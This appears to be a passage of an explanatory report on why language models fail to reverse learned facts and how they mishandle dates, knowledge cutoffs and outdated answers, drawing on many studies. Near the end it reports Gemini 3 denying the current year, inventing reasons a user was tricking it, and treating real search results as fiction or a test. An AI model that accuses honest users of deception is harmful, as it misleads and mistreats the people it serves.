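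Even the largest version of GPT-3 could not reverse a fact that it had learned only through training, but every version could reverse one given in the prompt. When the researchers included the fact in one order, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for it in the other, every version was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

### Why the learning runs one way

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Let A stand for a name and B for a description. The penalty that training tries to reduce for the sentence "A is B" is

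−log P(A) − log P("is" | A) − log P(B | A, "is").

The last term shrinks when the model gives B a higher probability after A. A question that mentions B and asks for A depends on the probability of A after B, which does not appear in any term of the penalty. An update to the weights could still raise that probability, but only as a side effect.

A person who learned the same fact could work backwards from it. Bayes' rule gives

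P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose there are 1,000 people and 1,000 descriptions, and at first every pairing is equally likely. Someone then learns that person A fits description B with probability 0.9, while each of the other 999 people still fits it with probability 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given B rises from 0.001 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.001), or about 0.47. A language model computes the probability of B given A and the probability of A given B separately, from different contexts. It does not use Bayes' rule to derive one from the other, and ordinary training includes no check that they agree.

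Bayes' rule does not require a model of text to infer "B is A" from "A is B". The model estimates how often a description follows a name and how often a name follows a description, and a body of text could contain many sentences of one form and none of the other. Berglund and colleagues instead criticize their models for not learning that people often state the same fact in both orders. A good learner that sees "A is B" should therefore expect "B is A" to be more common too.

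"The Reversal Curse" tentatively suggests that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B, without making the reverse change to its representation of B. The reverse change would also make sense, but each update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A.

In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and others proved this argument mathematically for a very simple model with one layer, as summarised in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A, and the model's probability of answering the reverse question correctly never rises above chance.

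Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by another method in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The weights in their one-layer model act like a table with a score for every pairing of an input name with an output name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the score for producing Bob when the input is Alice. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the score for producing Alice when the input is Bob, which ends up equal to the score for every other wife in the data.

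These proofs leave out most of what a large model contains, but there is similar evidence from larger models. Grosse and colleagues, cited by Berglund and colleagues, estimated how much individual training examples influenced the predictions of models with up to 52 billion weights. When a prompt contained A and the model had to produce B, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A.

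### Word order or a missing concept

The reversal curse could also arise because models do not understand inverse relations. A model might learn "A is the father of B" without grasping that this makes B the child of A.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. For the people in the test, the text stated each family relationship in one order only, such as "A is the father of B", where B is a son. The researchers could then separate the two explanations with a pair of questions:

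- "Who is the son of A?" The model has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer comes after A, as it did in the training text.
- "Who is the father of B?" The question uses the same relation as the training text, but the model has to go from B back to A.

Under the best training conditions, accuracy was above 95 per cent on questions like the one about the son but only about 50 per cent on questions like the one about the father. If the difficulty had been with inverse relations, the question about the son should have been harder. Friendship provides another test because if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, so no inverse word is needed. Reversed questions about symmetric relations like this were about as hard as reversed questions about fathers and sons.

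Unlike in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the reversed questions did not fall to zero. This may be because the models in this study were also trained on thousands of other relationships in both directions, and on answering reversed questions about them.

The study is good evidence that word order can cause the curse without any failure to understand the relation. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because Zhu and colleagues built the text from a small set of templates, mostly ran each experiment once, and did not test for the curse in a model already trained on ordinary text.

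### When the name comes first

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues found that the order of the training text also affects how models answer multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is already in the prompt. They fine-tuned several open chat models on text about the invented people from the earlier experiment, then tested the models with open questions and four-option ones. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply, so a low score can reflect a few shared words.

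| Order in training text | Open question: give the description | Open question: give the name | Four options: pick the description | Four options: pick the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

After name-first training, the model could almost never produce a name from a description, but it picked the right name from a list 78.3 per cent of the time. After description-first training, it usually produced the right name from a description, but when it had to choose from a list that included the right name, its accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

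Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the question. A model that starts from a name must then recall the matching description, which description-first training does not teach it to do.

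In one example, Llama-2-13B was trained on text stating that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him. When asked for names without options, it scored 91.0 on facts of this kind. A user could therefore get the right composer from an open question and a confident false statement from a multiple-choice one.

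Extending the training from 3 to 20 passes through the data still left the multiple-choice scores near chance. Training on sample multiple-choice questions with their answers improved scores only on questions about the people in those samples.

### Why models that fill in blanks do better

A masked diffusion model is a language model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. In training, it restores randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Such models suffer much less from the reversal curse. When Zhu and colleagues trained one on text about their invented people, its accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

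The usual explanation is that randomly hiding words sometimes removes A from "A is B", which trains the model to recover A from B. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because training on "___ is B" puts the blank before B, while the reverse question, "B is ___", puts it after. Some mechanism must let the model apply what it learned with the blank in the first position when the blank is in the second.

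They locate the link in the way a transformer, the standard design for language models, combines information. To fill a blank, the model gives each visible token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the result. In a one-layer model, the amount that B adds to the score of A is

α × Y(B→A),

where α is the attention weight on B and Y(B→A) is the evidence for A that the model has stored under B. In most modern designs, the position of B affects α but not Y. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(B→A), and "B is ___" draws on the same stored number. An ordinary left-to-right model that trains on "A is B" raises Y(A→B) instead, which is no help with the reverse question.

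Jeon and colleagues tested the account on short strings that contained a lower-case letter, the matching capital and filler. In training, the lower-case letter always came first. When they reversed the order and hid the lower-case letter, a one-layer diffusion model restored it in 34 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the string. A comparable left-to-right model scored 0 per cent at every length. Both models were at least 96 per cent accurate in the original order.

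The account also predicts that the benefit shrinks if position affects the stored evidence, and it did. For ten-character strings, reverse accuracy fell from 43.1 to 11.5 per cent with a position-marking method that mixes positions into the stored evidence. It rose to 99.8 per cent with a method that does not alter the evidence and disturbs attention less.

The proof covers only one layer and relies on simplifying assumptions about attention, but LLaDA, a large diffusion model, showed the same signs of shared learning. Training it on parent-and-child sentences in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer to the reversed question, though that probability stayed below the one for the trained order. The theory does not explain how a model learns which relations are reversible. "Alice admires Bob" does not imply that Bob admires Alice, so a model that reversed every sentence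 would make new mistakes.

### Remedies for left-to-right models

The most direct remedy is to include both orders in the training text. Zhu and colleagues did this for people's jobs, with sentences such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared. Reversing only some facts may not be enough. Berglund and colleagues described some people in both orders, but this did not help their models reverse facts about anyone else. Adding reversed text on a large scale can also distort the patterns of ordinary language or require people to write paraphrases.

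Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called the identity bridge, which adds statements that carry no new information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 100 randomly matched couples, using three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

They included the question about Alice's husband's name six times for each couple. They then asked who Bob's wife was, which the training text never stated directly. Accuracy was about 50 per cent, compared with almost zero after training on the forward fact alone.

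How well the remedy works depends heavily on the question used and the length of the names. When Ma and colleagues replaced the question about the wife of Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is? Alice", the model never learned to reverse the fact. Instead, it repeated the name in the question about 60 per cent of the time, giving Bob as the wife of Bob. Accuracy also fell with longer names, from nearly 100 per cent when each "name" was a one-token number to only 10 per cent for names of three tokens. Many real names are at least that long, so the method is still far from practical.

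Training with blanks can also help left-to-right models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give a model a copy of each sentence with some parts blanked out and train it to predict the complete sentence that follows. They compare this with masked language modelling, an older method in which the model fills in each blank using the words on both sides.

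In their experiments, most or many of the training facts appeared in both directions, so the model could learn that the relations were reversible. The test used other facts, which had appeared in only one direction. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that each model answered correctly. The last column gives the results when the blanks never covered the source, which is the name or term that came first in the training sentence.

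| Facts | Masked language model | Left-to-right model trained with blanks | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero on all three. The gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret for the nonsense words and the celebrities, because the researchers used a pretrained BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, for one method and a pretrained Gemma 3, with 4 billion, for the other.

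### Two entries for one fact

The last column of the table fits the derivation from the training penalty. If the model never has to predict A from B, it does not learn to, however many other blanks it fills in. Predicting the source is necessary but may not be sufficient. For the abstract symbols, the masked language model succeeded reliably only when the blanks sometimes covered the source and sometimes the target, the item at the other end of the fact. Similarly, the identity bridge "The name of Alice is? Alice" makes the model predict Alice but does not connect her to Bob.

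Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at what a repaired model had stored. The training may give the model a single representation of the fact, which it can use in either direction. Or the model may store "from A, produce B" and "from B, produce A" as separate entries, as a bilingual dictionary lists a pair of words once in each half.

Researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered, for 20 facts in both directions. The activations for the two directions of a fact were far apart, whereas a single shared representation should have produced similar ones.

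A fact and its reverse could be stored far apart and still be connected in a regular way, if the same shift in the activations always led from one to the other. To check, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. From the difference between two sets of activations, the probe had to judge whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two different facts. For the left-to-right model, it could not tell a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. For the masked language model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

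These results suggest that the repaired models had learned a second entry for each fact, with no special link between the two entries. However, the probe could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link might exist.

The finding is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. In their theory, "___ is B" and "B is ___" share the entry Y(B→A) because both require producing A from B. Producing B from A uses a separate entry, Y(A→B). Filling in blanks trains both entries, so a diffusion model can answer in both directions without a single representation of the fact.

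If the directions are separate, a developer who corrected the name of Alice's husband in one direction might leave the old answer in place in the other. The model would then contradict itself about a fact it had once reported consistently. Berglund and colleagues cite a similar result from model editing, in which researchers changed a stored fact but the change did not carry over to the reverse direction.

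### How large the gap is in newer models

The gap was much smaller in the WikiProfile results from Calderon and colleagues than in the experiments with invented people. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions.

The gap may be smaller in newer models because they learned both directions from separate texts, not because they learned to reverse sentences. Facts on Wikipedia often appear elsewhere on the internet in other words and other orders. Berglund and colleagues made this point about large training sets in general, and expected the curse to persist mainly for facts that people rarely state in the reverse order. WikiProfile does not record how often each order occurred in training, so its results cannot show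 whether a model reverses facts or has seen them in both orders.

The test for encoding runs in the same direction as a direct question, so limiting the comparison to encoded facts could favour direct questions. This bias can explain only a small part of the gap for GPT-5, because the model had encoded nearly all the facts.

Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by about 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Thinking may help more on reverse questions because it lets a model approach them from the other direction. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list some actors, recall each one's mother and stop when it found a match. The fact would then be in its context, where even GPT-3 could reverse it. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation, and thinking could also help by providing extra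 computation and related facts, which improve recall in general.

### A failure of learning or of recall

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. Their main evidence is that, in multiple-choice format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. They reason that if the models lacked the link from B to A, they should have done poorly on reverse questions in any format. Lin and colleagues also favour this view, because Llama-3-8B picked 78.3 per cent of names correctly after name-first training.

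A model can also pass a multiple-choice test by recalling facts about the options. For example, the answer to the WikiProfile-style question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is Oasis. A model that sees Oasis among four options can recall where the band first played and match it to the question. This uses only the link from the band to the club, so a right answer does not show that the model has a link from the club to the band. Lin and colleagues' results support this interpretation, because their models tended to start from the names and did badly when training had not taught them to go from a name to a description.

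The probability test by Berglund and colleagues avoids the problem because the right name does not appear in the prompt. If GPT-3 had stored a weak link from the description to the name, it should have given the right name at least a slightly higher probability than a random one, and it did not. Together with the 0 per cent scores from Coda-Forno and colleagues, this is strong evidence that a left-to-right model usually fails to learn the reverse link when it has seen a fact in only one order.

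For many well-known facts, failed recall explains the errors better than missing links do. If the training data contained a fact in both orders, the model may have learned both links, but one more weakly, and thinking or a hint may be enough for it to recall the fact through the weaker link. The direct evidence for missing links comes mostly from small or old models, and nobody has shown which explanation accounts for most of GPT-5's remaining 9-point gap.

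People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as their experiment, in which learning a fact in one direction gave models no detectable help in recalling it in the other.

### Why the model can look evasive

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Tom Cruise's mother is and gets the right answer, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In a new conversation, the user asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. The user may conclude that the chatbot is withholding the answer, because a person who knows that she is his mother also knows that he is her son.

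That conclusion depends on the model using the same stored information for both questions. If it has learned to name the mother when given the son, but not the son when given the mother, "I don't know" can be an accurate report of what it can produce. The reply also doesn't contradict the earlier answer about the mother. The model does contradict itself if it guesses and names another actor's family, or denies that she has a famous son, but a missing link can cause those errors without any aim to mislead.

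GPT-4 may have been reluctant to answer some questions in the celebrity experiment. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, and it could have applied that training too broadly, to celebrities' parents. The prompt also told the model to answer "I don't know" when it did not know, and gave an example in which it said this about someone's mother. To check whether privacy training explained the gap, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained as assistants. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

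A user can test whether the reversal curse explains the inconsistency by asking both questions in the same conversation. Once the chatbot has written that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, the fact is in its context, and it should be able to name her son. If it still doesn't, the reversal curse is no longer a good explanation, and the user has reason to look for another, such as a rule against discussing private individuals.

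Researchers who test a model for lying have to ask the neutral question in the same direction as the question they ask when the model is under pressure. Otherwise, the model may give a wrong answer about the son because of the question's direction rather than the pressure.

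## Dates, knowledge cutoffs and outdated answers

Asked who governs Pennsylvania, a language model may name Tom Wolf in one conversation and Josh Shapiro in another. Both answers were once true, since Wolf held the office until January 2023 and Shapiro succeeded him. They contradict each other only if they are about the same day. To explain such a clash, we need to separate four dates:

- The stated cutoff is the date at which the developer says the training data end.
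- The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge of a subject in fact reaches, and it can differ from subject to subject.
- The assumed present is the date the model takes to be today, which may come from its training or from its context.
- The reference date is the date the question is about. "Who governs Pennsylvania?" is about today, while "Who governed Pennsylvania in 2020?" is not.

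Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early Meta model, who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, and it named Tom Wolf. The correct answer was Josh Shapiro, but the model's training data ended in September 2022, before he was elected, so the data could not have included the result.

A newer model could name Wolf for any of three reasons. Its effective cutoff for Pennsylvania politics may be earlier than its stated cutoff. It may answer as if it were still 2022, when Wolf was governor. Or it may have stored both names and have the correct date, but still produce the more familiar name. In the second case, the model can name Wolf in one context and Shapiro in another even though its stored information about Pennsylvania hasn't changed.

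### Why knowledge stops short of the stated cutoff

Suppose a developer collects text up to the end of 2023, and people have written about Pennsylvania's governor at a steady rate since Wolf took office in 2015. Wolf is the governor in about eight years of that text and Shapiro in one. A base model that matched these proportions would complete "The governor of Pennsylvania is" with Wolf about 89 per cent of the time (8/9), even though he left office a year before the text ends.

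*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's effective cutoff often differs from its reported one. It estimated the effective cutoff by testing which dated version of a document the model predicts best. The paper gives two reasons for the difference. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its newer releases still contain many old pages. Software that removes duplicates also misses near-copies, so several outdated versions of one article can remain in the training text.

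Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, list results from testing which period's Wikipedia text a model predicts best. The training data of RedPajama-7B, an open model, ended in June 2023, but the model best predicted text from June 2019. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the gap was about three years.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for effective cutoffs by asking models about news events. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. They kept only questions whose answers people could not reliably have predicted before the event, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.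 An algorithm then searched the scores, in order of event date, for points where the average changed abruptly. The table gives results for four models from 2025.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates at which scores fell | Refusals after the last fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
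| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two dates, such as Claude Sonnet 4, have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A developer might first train a model on a large collection of text that ends in early 2023, then on a smaller amount of later text.

Refusals complicate this reading. In February 2023, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, but its refusal rate also rose from 28.7 to 46.8 per cent. If each refusal scored zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered in both periods, so it did no worse on those questions. It may have refused more often because it had less information about the later period, or because post-training made it more likely to decline questions about recent events.

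Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before its stated cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its scores held up until September 2023.

### The year a model states and the year it implies

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed present in two ways. In one, the model continues the words "In [year] there". If "was" or "were" is more probable than "is", "are" or "will", the model is treating the year as past. The implied year is the first year y for which

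P(past tense | y) < P(present or future tense | y).

In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Estimates from the best-predicted version of Wikipedia were off by 2.71 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the smaller error as an advantage of their method, but the two methods may measure different things. A model can be trained on many sentences written in 2023 and still predict the 2019 version of an article best.

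The other measure, the stated year, is the average answer to ten prompts that directly ask for the current year. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave years that averaged 2011 after pre-training, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of its post-training, fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

To find out what had changed, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered conversations. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which included every example with a year, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead added 200 to every such number, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions thus made the answer stable, and the years in the conversations influenced which year the model gave.

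The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. To study the implied year, the researchers replaced part of the hidden state at the year in one prompt with the matching part from a prompt about another year, and the tense changed to suit the new year. This resembles the recall of a fact, with the year as the subject and its tense as the fact. To study the stated year, they disabled parts of the network at one token at a time. The parts that mattered differed between prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and the first token often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time.

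Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a new target. The table shows the results for two of the targets on versions of OLMo2-1B.

| Method | Target 2005: stated, implied | Target 2041: stated, implied |
|---|---|---|
| Give the year in the system prompt | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2024 |
| Fine-tune on conversations with shifted years | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2040 |
| Edit the weights to change the stated year | 2005, 2023 | 2041, 2020 |
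| Edit the weights to change the implied year | 2023, 1999 | 2023, 2041 |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. Researchers trained a version of the model with a year in its system prompt. Over 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the system prompt moved this version's stated year exactly to the target in 94.6 per cent of cases and its implied year in 1.7 per cent. Without this training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent.

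Fine-tuning on shifted years came close to moving both the stated year and the implied year for targets near the present, but for a target of 2223 the implied year stayed at 2022. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for the implied year, moving it in 53.3 per cent of cases, and got the stated year right every time. Qwen3.5-9B also got the stated year right every time, but moved the implied year in only 1.1 per cent of cases.

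A model told that the year is 2041 can agree and still write about 2030 in the future tense. The two responses come from habits learned at different stages of training, so the contradiction doesn't suggest that the model is concealing anything.

The year implied by a model's choice of tense may also be weak evidence of what the model believes. Nearly everything people have written about 2030 is in the future tense, and a new system prompt doesn't change those texts. A model may continue "In 2030 there" with "will" because such sentences usually continue that way. But this also weakens the claim that the model has a belief about the date. A belief, in the sense used here, predicts answers across many contexts, and no single year predicts both the date the model gives and the tense it uses.

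### Models that have the new fact but give the old one

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether a model that names a former office holder lacks the newer name or merely prefers the older one. They looked for cases that meet two conditions:

P(old name | question) > P(new name | question)

P(new name | question with a date) ≫ P(old name | question with a date).

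One study tested four small open base models on 8,746 changes of office, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. It kept only the cases in which the dated question gave the new name a reasonably high probability. Depending on the model, 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of those met both conditions. A short date prefix made the model favour the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of the cases that did.

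That recovery rate does not generalise to all outdated answers, because the researchers selected cases in which a date already helped. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rate, these cases made up only about 7 per cent of all changes of office, while the old name was more probable than the new one in over half. In most of the remaining cases, either the model lacked the new name or the date did not help enough.

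The pattern is much more common in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a benchmark built on a single reform, in which Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. The commune of Hòa Hiệp, for example, was in the province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province such places belong to. Each question had three versions. One had no cue, one began with "As of" and a month and year after the reform, and one began with "After the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half the places when the question named the reform.

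Without a cue, 14 of the 20 models that passed gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of places. The other six did better but were far from consistent, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 51 per cent, Grok-4.7 at 41 per cent and GPT-6-Luna at 24 per cent. Eight models reached 100 per cent when the question named the reform, and six did when it gave only a date.

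The kind of cue made a large difference for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20 per cent of places when the question included a date, and for 78 per cent when it named the reform. Naming the reform can also give away part of the answer, namely that the province has probably changed. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the test, rose from 0 to 43 per cent with this cue, perhaps by guessing a neighbouring province. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the date, which mentions no change, as the better measure of what a model has stored.

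Cues also caused new errors on places that the reform had not affected. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign these places to neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on them by 18 to 21 percentage points.

Some of the "old" answers were less misleading than they appear from the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province alone in just 2 per cent of its answers but mentioned it in 86 per cent, usually after the old one, so a user who read one of those answers in full would learn about the change.

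The questions also named districts that no longer exist, so a model might reasonably have read them as being about the old map. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of answers, which suggests that their earlier answers had followed the wording of the question. But for new names that had also existed before the reform, a DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did 49 per cent of the time. A different reading of the question explains those answers less well.

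A model that is about equally likely to give the old answer or the new one can also contradict itself when the question stays the same. Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times about each of 80 of the questions without a cue. All three answers fell into the same category, such as "new province only" or "old province only", for just 56 per cent of the questions.

There is far more old text about the provinces than new text, which may be why models answer with the old map. This remains a plausible guess because neither Phan and Nguyen nor Hossain and colleagues measured how often each version appeared in the training data.

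### Answering from an earlier date

Models can also make the opposite mistake and use recent facts in answers about the past. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, give the example of asking a model to describe Twitter as of 1 May 2015. The right answer leaves out Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 and its new name, X, but models often include them. Stronger models are not reliably better at this, because they have memorised more of the later facts.

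The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" kept more later facts out of the models' answers than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although the two set the same limit. Each worked better when placed before the question than after it. If the models could apply the date limit reliably, the wording and position of the instruction should have made little difference.

Ding and colleagues argue that training on correct answers is not enough, because the same sentence about Musk is acceptable in an answer as of 2023 but not in one as of 2015. They instead trained two small Qwen models to check a proposed answer against a date, name any facts from after that date and give a verdict. The average rate of these leaked facts fell by about 42 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 38 points in the 14-billion-parameter one.

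The amount of text about each version of a fact could explain both this result and the seemingly opposite Vietnamese results, where models used facts that were too old. People have written a great deal about Musk's purchase of Twitter and much less about the new provinces of individual Vietnamese communes. If models tend to give the more familiar version, a date in the prompt has to overcome that tendency, whether that version is too old or too new.

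### Detecting an outdated answer

Methods based on uncertainty tend to miss outdated answers, because a model can be very confident in a name that was right for years. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They measured the chance that a method gives a higher score to a fact that has changed since the model's training than to one that hasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The existing methods they tried, most of them based on uncertainty, achieved 0.49 to 0.57. A probe trained on the internal activations of six open models achieved 0.83 to 0.95.

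They also trained a probe to separate outdated names from invented ones, and it scored 0.89 to 0.99. A model that says Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 is repeating something that was once true, while a model that names someone who has never held the post has made the answer up. Both errors look equally confident to a user.

The weights cannot contain a record of a change that happened after training, so it is puzzling that activations could reveal one. The probe may instead rely on signs that a change was likely, such as how long the person had been in office when the training data ended. Elbadry and colleagues argue that it reads the state of the model's knowledge. When they gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, the probe almost always gave a higher score to the model whose training ended before the change. But the probe reads the activations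 at the start of the answer, where the two models may be naming different people, so the test does not establish what the probe detects.

Hossain and colleagues had much less success, with scores of 0.47 to 0.66, but they were trying to detect a different problem, in which the model has stored the new name but tends to give the old one. A detector that works well on facts that changed after training may therefore miss the errors in the Vietnamese test, where the model had already learned about the change.

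### Confusion about the date in deployed systems

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post, quoted by Van Adrichem and colleagues, that when he tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release, the model kept denying that the year was 2025 and making up reasons why he must be tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the model could see the year, it wrote of "a massive case of temporal shock".

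One conversation can show that a failure is possible, even in a model that was among the most capable of its time. It can't show how common the failure is, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones. It also can't establish the cause, although the missing internet connection is an obvious possibility.

In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a 2025 discussion on Google's developer forum, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the ordinary web app, but in AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, it kept giving the year as 2024. Another user explained that the web app gives the model tools such as search, which it can use to look up the date. The two interfaces may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that access to these tools caused the difference.

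Even without a clock, a model could infer from the delay between its training cutoff and its release that today is later than anything in its training text. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a stated cutoff of January 2025 and came out in May 2025, so members of the public were always using it at least four months after the cutoff. A model that instead assumes its training data end today is reasoning poorly about its own situation, and can accuse an honest user of lying as a result.

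### What a date or a search tool repairs

The simplest remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt. The model then usually gives the right year when asked, but it often still gives outdated facts. Phan and Nguyen tested this remedy on 12 models with thinking switched off, using questions that did not name the old province. With the date included, ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers.

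The date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. For GPT-6, moving it there, phrased as "As of", reduced the share of answers that gave only the old province by 74 percentage points. With thinking switched on, a date in the question eliminated such answers in seven of eight models, while with a date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave them 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish only what today's date is (the assumed present), leaving the model to work out which period the question is about (the reference date), while a date in the question specifies that period. They designed these comparisons after seeing their first results and ran most of them only once, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

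A date in the system prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested nine models on standard questions with such answers, changing only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. Phan and Nguyen report that this changed scores by up to 14 percentage points.

Users and even researchers may not know that their prompt contains a date, because many open models come with a template that inserts one automatically. If the template inserts the current date, someone who asks the same question on two days sends two different prompts and may get two different answers, even with greedy decoding. The template for Llama 3.1 uses 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date, according to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026).

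Giving a model access to the date doesn't help if the model doesn't check it. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returns today's date, without telling them to use it. With thinking switched off, five never used it. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29 per cent of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

A search tool can supply facts that the model never learned, but it may also return old pages. When seven small models that did not know about the Vietnamese reform received only up-to-date passages, 2 to 19 per cent of their answers were outdated. When they also received an old passage, 14 to 30 per cent were outdated, and labelling each passage with its date lowered this share by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5 per cent of the time. They also differed from the other seven in size or developer, so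 prior knowledge may not be the only reason for their lower rate.

A model may also find the right pages but doubt them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its displayed thinking had likened the search results, which were dated 2026, to satire or an alternate reality. In another example, the model took the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it with a made-up scenario. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway.

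Such an answer is hard to classify under definitions of honesty that compare a claim with the speaker's judgement. If the displayed thinking is an accurate record, the model told the user something true that it considered fictional, so the answer was truthful but not sincere. Alternatively, the model may have changed its mind before answering, or taken the question to be about the world described in the search results. In either case, the answer was also sincere. The thinking alone doesn't show which of these happened.

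## How a conversation changes what the model says is true

Ten rounds of discussion can add thousands of words to a model's context, while a date in the system prompt adds one line. After those ten rounds, the model may answer a question differently than it did at the start.

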